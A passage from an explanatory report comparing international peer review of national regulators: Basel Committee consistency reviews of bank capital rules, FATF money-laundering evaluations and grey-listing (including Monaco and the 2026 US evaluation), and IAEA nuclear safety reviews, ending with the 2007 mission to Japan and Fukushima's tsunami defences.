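| Standardised approach | 100 | 10.5 |
| Bank's own model, without a floor | 60 | 6.3 |
| Bank's own model, with the floor | 72.5 | about 7.6 |

The floor raises this bank's requirement by about a fifth. It also changes the bank's incentives, because a new model that gave 50 instead of 60 would not reduce its requirement. The floor does not affect a bank whose model gives 80, which is already above it.

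The bank in the example still needs much less capital than under the standardised approach, so the floor is a compromise. The floor also makes the standardised weights more important, because a country that sets one of them too low lowers the floor as well.

### How members check each other's rules

Each member has to turn these standards into national law, and one generous definition can let its banks hold much less capital. In 2012 the Committee set up the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) to find such differences. The Committee's *RCAP* page describes three levels. On the first, timeliness, members report which standards they have adopted and the Committee publishes their progress. On the second, consistency, experts from other members compare the text of a country's rules with the standard. The third, outcomes, covers whether banks in different countries calculate similar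 ratios for similar risks. The Committee began work on this level with studies of risk weights like the one above, according to its *Basel III Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013).

The second level is the peer review, which covers jurisdictions with 90 per cent of the world's banking assets, according to the Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025). The Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out the current rules for reviewers. A review takes about a year. The jurisdiction's authorities first assess their own rules. They agree the scope with the leader of the review team and choose a sample of banks, normally with at least 60 per cent of the assets of the banks that the standard covers. For the rules on risk weights, the team typically has a leader and six assessors, who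 must be independent of the jurisdiction under review.

Two assessors cover each part of the rules. The first flags everything that does not clearly comply, and the second removes differences in wording that have no practical effect. The team then uses data from the sample banks to estimate how much each remaining deviation changes their ratios. Where it has no data, it relies on judgement. It also considers whether a deviation that is harmless now could matter within three years.

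The team grades each part of the rules and then the whole, on a scale of four:

| Grade | Combined effect of the deviations on financial stability or fair competition |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the jurisdiction has not adopted the standard |

Until 2025 the third grade had a harsher name, "materially non-compliant". The overall grade should normally be no more than one step above the grade for the weakest part. Rules stricter than the standard count as compliant but cannot make up for a deviation elsewhere.

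The most effective part of the process comes before the grades are published. The team discusses its preliminary findings with the authorities about four to six months before publication. Any amendment that the authorities complete by a cut-off date, about three months later, counts towards the grade. If they need more time to make a worthwhile change, they can ask for a delay, normally of no more than three months. A regulator can thus avoid a bad grade by fixing the rule. By the end of 2014 many of the jurisdictions under review had amended their rules in response to the findings, according to the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union concluded* (2014). The final grades therefore understate what the reviews achieve, although each report lists the amendments in an annex.

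A second group of three or four people checks whether the draft is fair and consistent with earlier reviews. The Committee then approves the report by consensus. Members who disagree can record their view in a footnote. The jurisdiction under review may comment but takes no part in the decision, and the Committee publishes the jurisdiction's reply with the report.

The reviewers examine only the rules, so their grades measure technical compliance, not effectiveness. They largely leave it to the IMF and the World Bank to check whether banks follow the rules and supervisors enforce them.

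### The grades of 2014

On 5 December 2014 the Committee published its reviews of the European Union and the United States. The EU report covered the nine member states that then belonged to the Committee, including the United Kingdom. An official from Canada's bank supervisor led the team, with experts from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States.

| Grade | Parts of the EU's rules | Parts of the US rules |
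|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |
| **Overall grade** | **Materially non-compliant** | **Largely compliant** |

The two sets of grades are similar except in the last lines. The EU's overall result was worse mainly because of its rules on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against the risk that such a contract loses value because the other party's finances deteriorate. EU law exempted banks' contracts with several kinds of customer from this requirement. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) for the EU also criticised reduced risk weights for loans to small and medium-sized companies. The Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) for the United States found that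 the weakest parts were the rules for securitisation, in which banks bundle loans and sell shares in them, and the standardised approach to trading risk.

EU officials acknowledged the deviation on derivatives but did not promise to remove it. They replied that the Committee had decided to overhaul the charge only that September, and that it would be hard to justify a new law before anyone knew the result. They disputed some other findings outright. EU law let banks split a large home loan into a well-secured part with a low weight and a riskier remainder. The reviewers thought the standard did not allow this, but the EU thought the standard's text did not rule it out. The Committee's 2017 standards went on to let countries split loans in a similar way, so a practice that reviewers identify as a deviation can turn out to be an improvement to the standard.

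The reviewers recognised that most large EU banks at the time had far more capital than the minimum, but their method did not let them give credit for this. The American Bankers Association has a related complaint about the whole programme, with its Hugh Carney (2025) calling in *ABA Viewpoint* for reviews that recognise outcomes and do more than tick boxes. The current handbook partly addresses this by telling assessors to put substance before form. Still, there is good reason not to excuse a weak rule because banks hold extra capital. They can pay that capital out to shareholders in a good year, after which only the rule limits how far their capital can fall.

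### A bad grade without a penalty

Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* pointed out that no other jurisdiction reviewed by then had received such a poor grade. But the EU paid no fine and kept its seats on the Committee, and foreign supervisors had no duty to treat its banks differently. When the EU rewrote its capital law ten years later, it kept the exemption for derivatives.

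Follow-up is weak too. After a review, a member has to report to the secretariat only if it changes its rules. Reviewers return to unresolved points in the next review, which can be many years away. According to its timetable, the Committee plans to publish its next reviews of risk weights in the EU and the United States in the second quarter of 2029.

Part of the reason the EU held out when many others amended their rules within months is probably legal. A supervisor that writes its own rulebook can change a definition before the cut-off date, but the EU had put its capital rules into legislation, which the European Parliament and national governments must agree to amend. The EU's size also matters, since banks that want to do business in Europe cannot easily stay away over a poor grade.

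### The final rules in late 2026

Late adoption has become a bigger problem than poor grades. The rules the Committee completed in 2017 were due to take effect in January 2023, with some parts phased in over five more years. At the end of September 2025, the output floor was in force in about 80 per cent of members and the new rules on trading risk in nearly 40 per cent. The Committee reports that all but a few members have announced that their banks must apply the standards by April 2027.

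The most important exception is the United States. In 2023 its regulators proposed a version that would have raised capital requirements for affected banks by 16 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Critics argued that loans would become more expensive and American banks would become less competitive with foreign rivals, while supporters thought the increase was essential for stability, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*. In 2024 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, proposed a smaller increase of 9 per cent for the largest banks, but neither version became law.

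A third proposal, in March 2026, would instead lower capital requirements. Roland (2026), in *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*, called it industry-friendly. The net cut is worth about $42.1 billion, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*, though that figure also includes changes to the leverage ratio, stress tests and the extra requirement for the largest banks. The regulators expect capital to remain substantially higher than before the financial crisis, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026).

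A cut in capital requirements does not by itself break the Basel agreement, because a country whose requirements exceed the minimum may lower them. Reviewers would have to judge whether the American text meets the standard. But the proposal set no date by which banks must comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). Michelle Bowman, who heads supervision at the Federal Reserve, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). A vote then would come nine years after the Committee agreed the standard.

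The European Union has applied most of the package since January 2025 but has postponed the part on trading risk to January 2027, so that its banks would not face the new charges before American ones. The United Kingdom, which now writes its own rules, also moved its starting date to January 2027. Its bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, cited uncertainty about American plans as a reason. A review published in December 2025 found British rules on stable funding and large exposures "largely compliant", according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025), but the review did not cover the new capital rules.

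One large member's delay thus became an argument for delay elsewhere, which is the kind of competition in leniency that the 1988 accord was meant to end. The Committee's one modest response is to automatically grade any member "non-compliant" if it has not published all its final rules on risk weights by 1 January 2028. The grade lasts until the member publishes them and still carries no penalty, but countries will no longer be able to avoid a grade by having no rule to examine.

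### Safer banks or shared mistakes

Changes in bank capital support the case for alignment. Capital ratios at large international banks were falling before 1988, and within five years of the accord the Group of Ten's main banks met a common minimum. After Basel III, capital rose well above its level before the crisis. Governments would surely have tightened their rules after 2008 without an agreement, but it is less likely that they would have gone as far, or kept the rules for as long, if each had expected its neighbours to stay lenient. The American argument over foreign rivals shows that the pressure to match lenient neighbours is strong even with an agreement in place.

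The main objection to shared capital rules is that any mistake in how they measure risk is repeated in every country that uses them. Banks everywhere then buy the assets that the rules treat as safer than they are. The clearest example is Greek government bonds, which European banks could hold with little or no capital against them. The banks lost heavily when Greece restructured its debt in 2012. Critics make a similar point about Basel II and highly rated mortgage securities, but that example is weaker, because most American banks were still under the 1988 rules when the financial crisis began.

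If each country wrote its own capital rules, one country's mistake might do less damage elsewhere. But internationally active banks could move business to wherever the rules most underestimated its risks.

Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank that failed in March 2023, provides evidence for both sides. It had bought bonds that fell in value when interest rates rose. American rules let a bank of its size leave these losses out of its capital ratio, including losses on bonds it might sell. The Basel standard counts losses on bonds a bank might sell, but the United States did not apply that part of the standard to such banks. Closer alignment would have given an earlier warning. But most of the losses were on bonds that the bank had said it would keep until they were repaid, and the Basel standard does not count those losses either.

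The Committee guards against shared mistakes partly by using rules that can fail in different ways. The leverage ratio does not use risk weights, so it still applies if those weights are badly wrong. The standards are also minimums, so a country that distrusts one of them can set a stricter requirement.

Finding the mistakes in a standard is harder, because peer reviewers check whether a country's rules match the standard, and judging how well it works is not part of their job. The programme's third level, which compares the results banks produce, comes closer to judging that. The Committee has suspended this work until members have fully implemented the new rules on risk weights, so each delay by a large member also postpones the best test of whether the output floor has worked.

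## Peer review with penalties: the Financial Action Task Force

The EU faced no penalty for its poor grade from the Basel Committee, and FSB peer reviews carry none either. But a poor result from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can reduce foreign investment in a country, even though the FATF has no more legal power than the Committee. The FATF publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks and investors respond to protect themselves.

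The FATF writes rules against money laundering, in which criminals disguise where their profits came from, and against the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The G7 set it up in 1989, and its first 40 Recommendations, published in 1990, dealt mainly with drug money. The FATF added rules on terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001 and later merged all its rules into a single set of 40. Under these Recommendations, governments must make laundering a crime and be able to confiscate the proceeds. Banks must check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, and the authorities must be able to find out who really owns a company. Like the Basel standards, the Recommendations are soft law.

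### Rules for countries outside the club

The FATF (2026) lists 38 member countries and territories, one of which, Russia, has been suspended since February 2023. Launderers could move their money elsewhere if only members applied the rules, so in 2000 the FATF published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, none of them members. Many people objected that a small group was punishing outsiders for breaking rules they had never agreed to. Israel and Russia, both on the list, later became members.

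The FATF has since given non-members a larger part in the system. Nine regional bodies, covering areas such as the Caribbean and West Africa, commit their own members to the Recommendations and evaluate them by the FATF's method. In total, more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the Recommendations. But the FATF still writes the rules and decides who goes on the lists. When it changed its procedures in 2022, ESAAMLG, the regional body for eastern and southern Africa, revised its own to match (ESAAMLG, 2025).

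### How an evaluation works

A mutual evaluation, the FATF's form of peer review, takes at least a year. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, describes the steps. The FATF's secretariat and the country agree on a timetable at least six months before the assessors visit. The secretariat then picks a team, usually of five, from experts whom other members have volunteered. The team includes specialists in law, finance and policing, and the secretariat looks for people who know the country's language and type of legal system. The visit normally lasts about ten working days, but the team that went to the United States in March 2026 stayed for nearly three weeks.

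The assessors give two sets of scores. For technical compliance, they rate the country's laws and institutions against each of the 40 Recommendations, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". For effectiveness, they give a rating of high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 outcomes the system should produce, such as convictions for money laundering or the confiscation of criminals' assets.

Unlike the Basel Committee, the FATF has scored effectiveness since 2013, after two decades of evaluations that concentrated on laws. Effectiveness is harder to judge than a legal text because the review team has to decide, for example, whether 30 convictions are a lot given how much crime the country has. This gives the country under review more room to argue. At least 27 weeks pass between the team's visit and the final debate. In that time, outside reviewers comment on the draft, and the team meets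 the country's officials to settle as many disputes as possible.

The remaining disputes go to the plenary, the meeting of all members. It has the final say on the ratings and wording, and must keep them consistent with other countries' reports. The report is then the FATF's own, which makes it harder for a government to dismiss as the opinion of five visiting assessors.

The follow-up depends on a country's scores. Countries that did well report back at intervals, and weaker ones go into enhanced follow-up, with closer checks. The FATF considers the weakest for listing. In the last round, a country reached this stage if, for example, it scored low on six of the 11 outcomes, or low or moderate on nine with at least two of them low. It then had a one-year observation period to improve. AML Intelligence, a trade publication, says a serious weakness of that round was the lack of guidance on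 how much progress would be enough.

A country that still falls short agrees an action plan with the FATF and goes on the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list. The FATF reserves the black list, which in October 2026 contained only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, for countries that do not cooperate or have made too little progress. According to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), the FATF asks all countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to apply stricter checks to business with Myanmar.

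### Monaco's four years

Monaco belongs to MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's regional body, rather than to the FATF. MONEYVAL's assessors visited in early 2022, and in a report adopted that December they called for better supervision, more money-laundering investigations and more confiscation. These demands are awkward for a tiny state whose economy depends largely on wealthy foreigners.

Monaco used its observation period to create a new authority that both analyses suspicious payments and supervises firms. This was not enough, and the FATF put Monaco on its grey list in June 2024. The action plan required few new laws. Instead, Monaco had to ask other countries more often for help in tracing criminal assets, seize more of those assets, impose tougher penalties and give its courts more investigating judges and prosecutors. In June 2025 the European Commission moved to add Monaco to the EU's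 list of high-risk countries, which requires European banks to apply extra checks.

To leave the grey list, a country must first persuade the FATF that it has substantially completed its plan. A small team then visits to confirm that the reforms are real and likely to last. Monaco had completed the first step but was still waiting for a decision in mid-October 2026, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). The FATF removed it on 30 October, along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By then Monaco had spent 28 months on the list, and almost four years had passed since MONEYVAL adopted the report.

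### What listing costs

The FATF does not ask anyone to stop doing business with grey-listed countries. But many banks use the list in their compliance software, so a new listing can automatically lead to more questions about each payment or a lower limit on lending. Some banks drop customers in the country. Investors may also use the list as a quick guide to risk. The effect of a listing is hard to measure because a country with weak controls might have lost investment anyway.

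Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, tried to separate the effect of listing from such other causes. They collected quarterly data for 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Gaps in the data reduced the main analysis to 81 countries, 28 of which the FATF had grey-listed. In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

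**capital inflow = β × grey-listing + control variables + country effect + error**

The grey-listing variable is 1 from three quarters before the FATF's announcement to three quarters after it, and 0 at other times. The coefficient β is the change in inflows associated with a listing, after controlling for the other terms in the equation.

The difficulty is deciding which other variables to include. Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 candidates, built from interest rates, credit ratings, commodity prices and similar data, and narrowed them down with a statistical method called double-selection lasso. It first picks the variables that best predict capital inflows, then those that best predict grey-listing, and the final equation includes both groups. Without the second group, β would also include the effect of anything that both gets countries listed and drives money away.

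They found that inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4.6 to 10.5. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 to 3.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. A country that produces $25 billion a quarter would lose about $1.9 billion of inflows in each quarter around the listing.

That is a surprisingly large effect. By the study's comparison, only about one in four of the quarterly falls in emerging economies during the global financial crisis were larger. The estimate also rests on few cases, because listings account for only 0.7 per cent of the observations. It shrinks to 4.8 per cent when the period around each announcement is cut to one quarter on either side.

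Lagarda and Verastegui used a similar method with data up to 2024 and 45 grey-listed countries. They found a much smaller fall, of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or about $325 million to $650 million a quarter for the same imaginary country. They also tested for a sudden drop at publication, when banks update their software, and found one of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The lower range is probably more accurate, because the two methods gave similar results and the study covers more listings.

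Some earlier studies found no clear effect from listing. Kida and Paetzold cite Robert Kudrle's study of 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007, in which listing made little systematic difference to their share of offshore banking. A later study of 126 countries by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro found no consistent effect on banks' total foreign claims. Lagarda and Verastegui attribute such results to the use of annual data, which can hide a drop lasting a few months. If they are right, some of the damage is brief. The two newer studies differ on how well countries recover. Kida and Paetzold saw inflows recover within a few quarters of the announcement, whereas Lagarda and Verastegui found that even removal from the list restored only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss.

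Collin, Cook and Soramäki counted messages between banks and found that grey-listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before. This fits the idea that foreign banks are the ones pulling back.

The threat of these losses seems to change laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker than others to criminalize terrorist financing in the way the FATF requires. Studies of listings probably understate this influence, because they do not count governments that reformed during the observation period and were never listed.

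### Better laws than results

The FATF's own figures show that laws are much easier to change than results. In a 2022 stocktake, it reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily implemented the 40 Recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Countries were far less successful at making these measures effective. For instance, about half had the laws and structures needed to identify companies' real owners, but only about one in ten was using them effectively.

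Part of this gap comes from how the FATF updates its ratings. A country that amends a law can ask for a new technical rating during follow-up, but its effectiveness ratings normally stay the same until the next evaluation, which may be ten years away. Even so, outdated ratings probably don't explain most of a gap this large.

Critics see the gap as proof that countries copy laws for show. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Lagarda and Verastegui cite, argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while harming their economies. A government under threat of listing can pass a model law in a few months but may need years to train investigators to trace money across several countries.

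The FATF has responded with a fifth round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, according to Lagarda and Verastegui, and puts more weight on effectiveness. Countries will be evaluated every six years. Each report includes a short list of the most important actions, and countries that have not dealt with them within three years risk a public listing, according to the AMLP Forum. The short list should also make it clearer to governments how to avoid a public listing. Monaco's plan, which demands more seizures and more prosecutors, suggests that the FATF can press for practical changes as well as laws.

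Even a good effectiveness score does not show that laundering has fallen. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so assessors count convictions, confiscations and inspections. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), which summarises a meeting of officials, banks and campaigners, puts spending on compliance at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but says that recorded confiscations remain small and that the preventive effect "goes unmeasured". The lack of such a measure after more than 35 years seriously weakens the case for the system.

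### Poor countries and charities

A bank may earn little from handling payments to a small, poor country, but one criminal payment could bring a large fine, so closing the accounts is often cheaper than checking them. This practice, called de-risking, can cut off migrants sending money home and importers paying for food, few of whom have anything to do with crime. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. They also warn that some money may move to informal dealers or crypto-assets, where the authorities see less of it.

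The FATF replies that its rules call for checks in proportion to the risk, not for banks to abandon whole groups of customers. In February 2025 it reworded its first Recommendation to make this clearer. But banks fear fines regardless of the wording. If they ignored the FATF's lists, poor countries would suffer less, but the lists would lose most of their force.

FATF has also changed which countries it considers for listing. Under criteria announced in October 2024, it gives priority to its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries whose financial sectors hold over $10 billion. It leaves out the least developed countries, a UN category, unless members agree that one of them poses a significant risk. In that case the country has two years to improve instead of one. This is a sensible correction, since a small, poor country's banks rarely matter much to international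 launderers. The list will change slowly, because countries already on it stay there until they complete their plans. Seven of the 22 jurisdictions in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), published in June, were least developed countries.

Charities complain instead that governments use the rules against critics. In December 2020 Türkiye passed a law that let its interior ministry suspend charity officials who were facing terrorism charges. The government presented the law as a response to the FATF, while human rights groups called it an attack on civil society. The FATF still put Türkiye on the grey list in October 2021 and urged it to supervise charities according to their actual risk.

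In 2016 the FATF withdrew its description of charities as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists. In 2023 it rewrote its Recommendation on charities to require focused and proportionate measures, so a government that burdens all charities alike no longer meets the standard. But the FATF designed its lists to punish controls that are too weak, and a government whose controls are too harsh still has little to fear from them.

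### The United States and the grey list

None of the 22 jurisdictions on the June 2026 grey list was a member of the FATF. This does not prove favouritism, because members are mostly richer and had to meet certain standards to join. Members have also been listed in the past. Türkiye was on the list until 2024. South Africa left it in October 2025, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2025). But neither is among the most powerful members. The FATF has not put Russia on its grey or black list since suspending its membership, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. Doing so would require consensus.

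The American evaluation, published on 1 December 2026, is a better test. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) summarises the findings. The assessors praised a "mature and highly capable" system and rated nine of the 11 outcomes high or substantial. They rated the other two low: supervision of businesses outside finance, such as law firms and estate agents, and transparency about who owns companies, which had also scored low in 2016.

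In the years between, the United States had started to fix the problem and then undid most of the fix. Congress required companies to report their real owners, and reporting began in January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains. The original rule would have covered 32 million companies. The assessors estimated that the narrower rule would cover about 11,667 foreign companies a year, and said the United States had not shown that this narrower coverage was in proportion to the risk.

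The United States was placed in enhanced follow-up rather than on the grey list. It has three years to carry out the main recommendations, one of which is to end the exemption for its own citizens. The FATF can defend keeping it off the list because two low scores and no moderate ones would have been far from the threshold in the last round. But that threshold is based on how many parts of a system are weak, and a single weak part can matter a great deal to the rest of the world if it lets people hide money behind companies in the largest economy.

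Listing the United States might not have achieved much anyway. The penalty works because foreign banks can give up business with listed countries, but very few banks could stop dealing in dollars. Any penalty that relies on markets will be strongest against small economies that depend on foreign finance. Monaco hired more prosecutors to get off the list. In contrast, five months after the assessors visited the United States, the US Treasury made permanent the exemption they had criticised.

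## Reviewing nuclear regulators: the IAEA and the Convention on Nuclear Safety

No international body puts a country on a grey list for regulating its nuclear plants badly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviews a country's nuclear regulator only if the government invites it, gives no overall grade and cannot punish a government for ignoring its advice. The IAEA inspectors in news reports about Iran do a different job.

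### Safeguards and safety

Safeguards are checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept them. IAEA inspectors compare a site's records with the material they find there, seal containers, install cameras and take samples that can reveal undeclared work. If a country breaks the rules, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can report it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. People who call for "an IAEA for AI" often have these inspections in mind. Safeguards inspectors do not judge whether a reactor is safe, for example whether its emergency generators are protected from flooding.

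The IAEA has far less authority over safety than over safeguards. Under its statute it can write safety standards, but it can apply them to a state's own nuclear activities only if that state asks. Governments accept safeguards largely because they fear each other's weapons, but they tend to see the safety of their own power stations as part of national energy policy and have been reluctant to let outsiders make decisions about it.

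### Three tiers of standards

The IAEA's safety standards have three levels. The top level is the Safety Fundamentals, a short document with ten principles. The first principle gives the main responsibility for safety to the operator, the company that runs the plant. The second makes governments responsible for setting up an independent regulator. The Safety Requirements, the next level, set out what states and operators must do to meet the principles, and the Safety Guides recommend ways of doing it.

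The standards on flooding, which an IAEA team summarised in 2011, show how the two lower tiers work together. Under a 2003 requirement, anyone assessing a site must consider whether a tsunami could threaten it, using both historical and prehistoric data. A guide from the same year recommends what engineers call a "dry site", where everything important for safety is built above the highest flood the plant must withstand. The guide also allows sea walls, but these need regular inspection and maintenance.

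Specialist committees on nuclear safety, radiation, waste and transport review the draft standards before a Commission on Safety Standards gives them a final review, according to the Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*. Many members of these committees work for national regulators, so regulators are more likely to accept the standards, but the standards are less likely to require something that hardly any country does yet.

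The standards bind the IAEA in its own operations, and they bind states in projects that the IAEA assists. Otherwise they are soft law, so a national regulator may copy a requirement into its own rules, adapt it or leave it out. The IAEA can find out what the regulator did only if the country invites a review or describes its rules in a report to other states.

### A treaty without penalties

The duty to report comes from the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty that took effect in October 1996 and covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party must have a regulator with adequate powers, money and staff, and must keep it effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. Each party must also ensure that operators assess each plant's safety throughout its life.

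Every three years, each party to the convention must submit a report for the others to review, as Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR (2026), explains. For the April 2026 meeting, reports were due by 1 September 2025. Parties had until mid-December to send written questions about each other's reports, and until mid-March to answer the questions they received. They then met in Vienna for two weeks and spent the first week in seven groups, each including countries with large nuclear programmes, small programmes and no nuclear power. Every country was supposed to present its report to its group and answer further questions.

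The group then agrees on a short review of each country, listing its good practices and challenges, and suggesting improvements. The group decides by consensus and includes the country under review, so that country probably has more influence over the wording than one reviewed by the OECD's bribery group. Nobody visits a plant to check the national report. The American regulator, the NRC, wrote its country's report jointly with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, according to *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026).

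The Convention has no penalties. Its drafters relied on the embarrassment of having to explain a weakness to other regulators, and on the expectation that a country would report progress three years later. But outsiders often cannot follow these discussions. By the 2026 meeting, only 12 of the 98 parties had put their reports on the IAEA's website. The IAEA publishes each remaining report 90 days after the meeting, unless the country that wrote it objects.

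### Reviews on the spot

The IAEA's review missions are separate from the Convention and go further because the reviewers travel to the country. The agency's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) examines regulators. The IAEA created it in 2006 by merging several older services, and France hosted the first full mission that year.

The government chooses the scope of the mission, and the regulator first assesses itself against IAEA standards. A team of mostly senior regulators from other countries then reads the documents, interviews officials and watches inspectors at work. The team may praise a "good practice", make a recommendation or, more mildly, offer a suggestion. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes the service as a way for regulators to learn from each other, "neither an inspection nor an audit".

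The IAEA also asks readers not to compare how many recommendations different countries receive. This is reasonable because one mission may cover far more than another, but it leaves the public with nothing like the FATF's ratings for comparing countries.

Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) examine individual power plants, including how the staff operate and maintain them. They do not replace the national regulator's inspections or a full assessment of the plant's safety. The operator decides whether to follow the team's advice, a choice the IAEA calls "entirely discretionary".

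### The 2007 mission to Japan

Japan had reorganised its nuclear regulation only a few years before it invited an IRRS mission. In 1999 an accident at a fuel factory in Tokaimura killed two workers, and investigators found that the authorities had not inspected the factory effectively. The government then created the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which started work in 2001. It put NISA inside an energy agency of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, according to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*. The ministry was therefore responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission wrote safety guides and double-checked NISA's licensing work, and a third organisation carried out some of the inspections.

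The IAEA's team spent six days in Japan in June 2007, after a preparatory visit in February. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of France's nuclear regulator, led ten experts from nine countries. They reviewed the regulation of nuclear power plants but not radiation protection, which Japan had left out of its request. They interviewed officials, visited the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant and discussed 12 policy topics with NISA, ranging from staff numbers to ageing equipment. None of the 12 was about earthquakes or tsunamis, and an earthquake struck Kashiwazaki-Kariwa less than three weeks after the team left.

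The team found several of the weaknesses that investigators would describe after the Fukushima accident:

| Subject | What the team found | Its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | NISA was "effectively independent" of the energy agency | Suggestion: make this clearer in law |
| Division of roles | Responsibilities of the different bodies seemed "intertwined" | Recommendation: clarify the roles of NISA and the Commission |
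| Severe accidents | No legal rules on accidents worse than those a plant was designed for | Suggestion: continue developing a systematic approach |
| Inspections | The law allowed inspections only at certain times | Recommendation: let inspectors work at any time |
| Foreign experience | Accidents abroad had usually not led to changes | Recommendation: check that operators learn from them |

The advice on independence is surprisingly mild. The team applied an IAEA requirement that a regulator be effectively independent of bodies that promote nuclear power, so that it can act without pressure from them. It decided that NISA met this requirement, and noted that the law required the minister to put safety first if safety and promotion conflicted. But the same minister was responsible for energy policy and signed the licences, and requiring him to put safety first is a weaker protection than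 giving the decision to someone else.

The team recorded that Japan had no legal rules on severe accidents because "Japanese plants are considered to be adequately safe", and it did not directly challenge this belief. The authorities had asked operators to make voluntary preparations for such accidents. The team's five high-priority pieces of advice included a staffing plan, a better management system and clearing up the confusion over the roles of NISA and the Commission. They did not cover severe accidents or NISA's independence. The team also called Japan's continuous improvement of its legal framework "highly commendable". An official who read only the summary would have had little reason to think anything was urgent.

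### What happened to the advice

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. About 45 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site and disabled most of the emergency power. Fuel melted in three reactors, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

An IAEA fact-finding team that visited in the following months found two of the issues from 2007 still open. The roles of NISA and the Commission still needed clarification, and NISA's independence was not apparent in the organisation that managed the accident. The team urged Japan to host a follow-up to the 2007 mission. Follow-up missions normally take place within a few years, but Japan had not asked for one before the accident.

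*The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the IAEA director general's 2015 report, concludes that the mission's suggestions on severe accidents "did not stimulate further efforts in this area". Japan had also been a party to the Convention from the start, and by 2008 the parties had met four times to review each other's reports, but its regulator was still inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

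The tsunami is an example of what both kinds of review could miss. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the plant's operator, had based its original flood level on the waves that reached Japan after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. In 2002 it made a new estimate based on a 1938 earthquake much closer to the plant, which almost doubled the expected height. NISA did not review the new figure, so the official one stayed the same.

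| Height above sea level | At Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|
| 3.1 metres | Tsunami height in the plant's licence |
| 4 metres | Level of the equipment that drew in seawater for cooling |
| 5.7 metres | TEPCO's estimate of 2002 |
| 10 metres | Ground around reactors 1 to 4 |
| 14 to 15 metres | Height the tsunami reached in 2011 |

TEPCO based its estimates only on fairly recent earthquakes, although the IAEA's 2003 requirement also called for historical and prehistoric data. Geologists had found sand that a tsunami in the year 869 had carried far inland on the same stretch of coast. In 2006 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission asked for plants to withstand very rare tsunamis, but it gave no method or specific criteria. NISA ordered operators to recheck their plants and wanted the results by 2009. TEPCO submitted incomplete interim reports and decided internally to delay the rest until 2016,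 Nuclear Engineering International reported, citing a Japanese inquiry.

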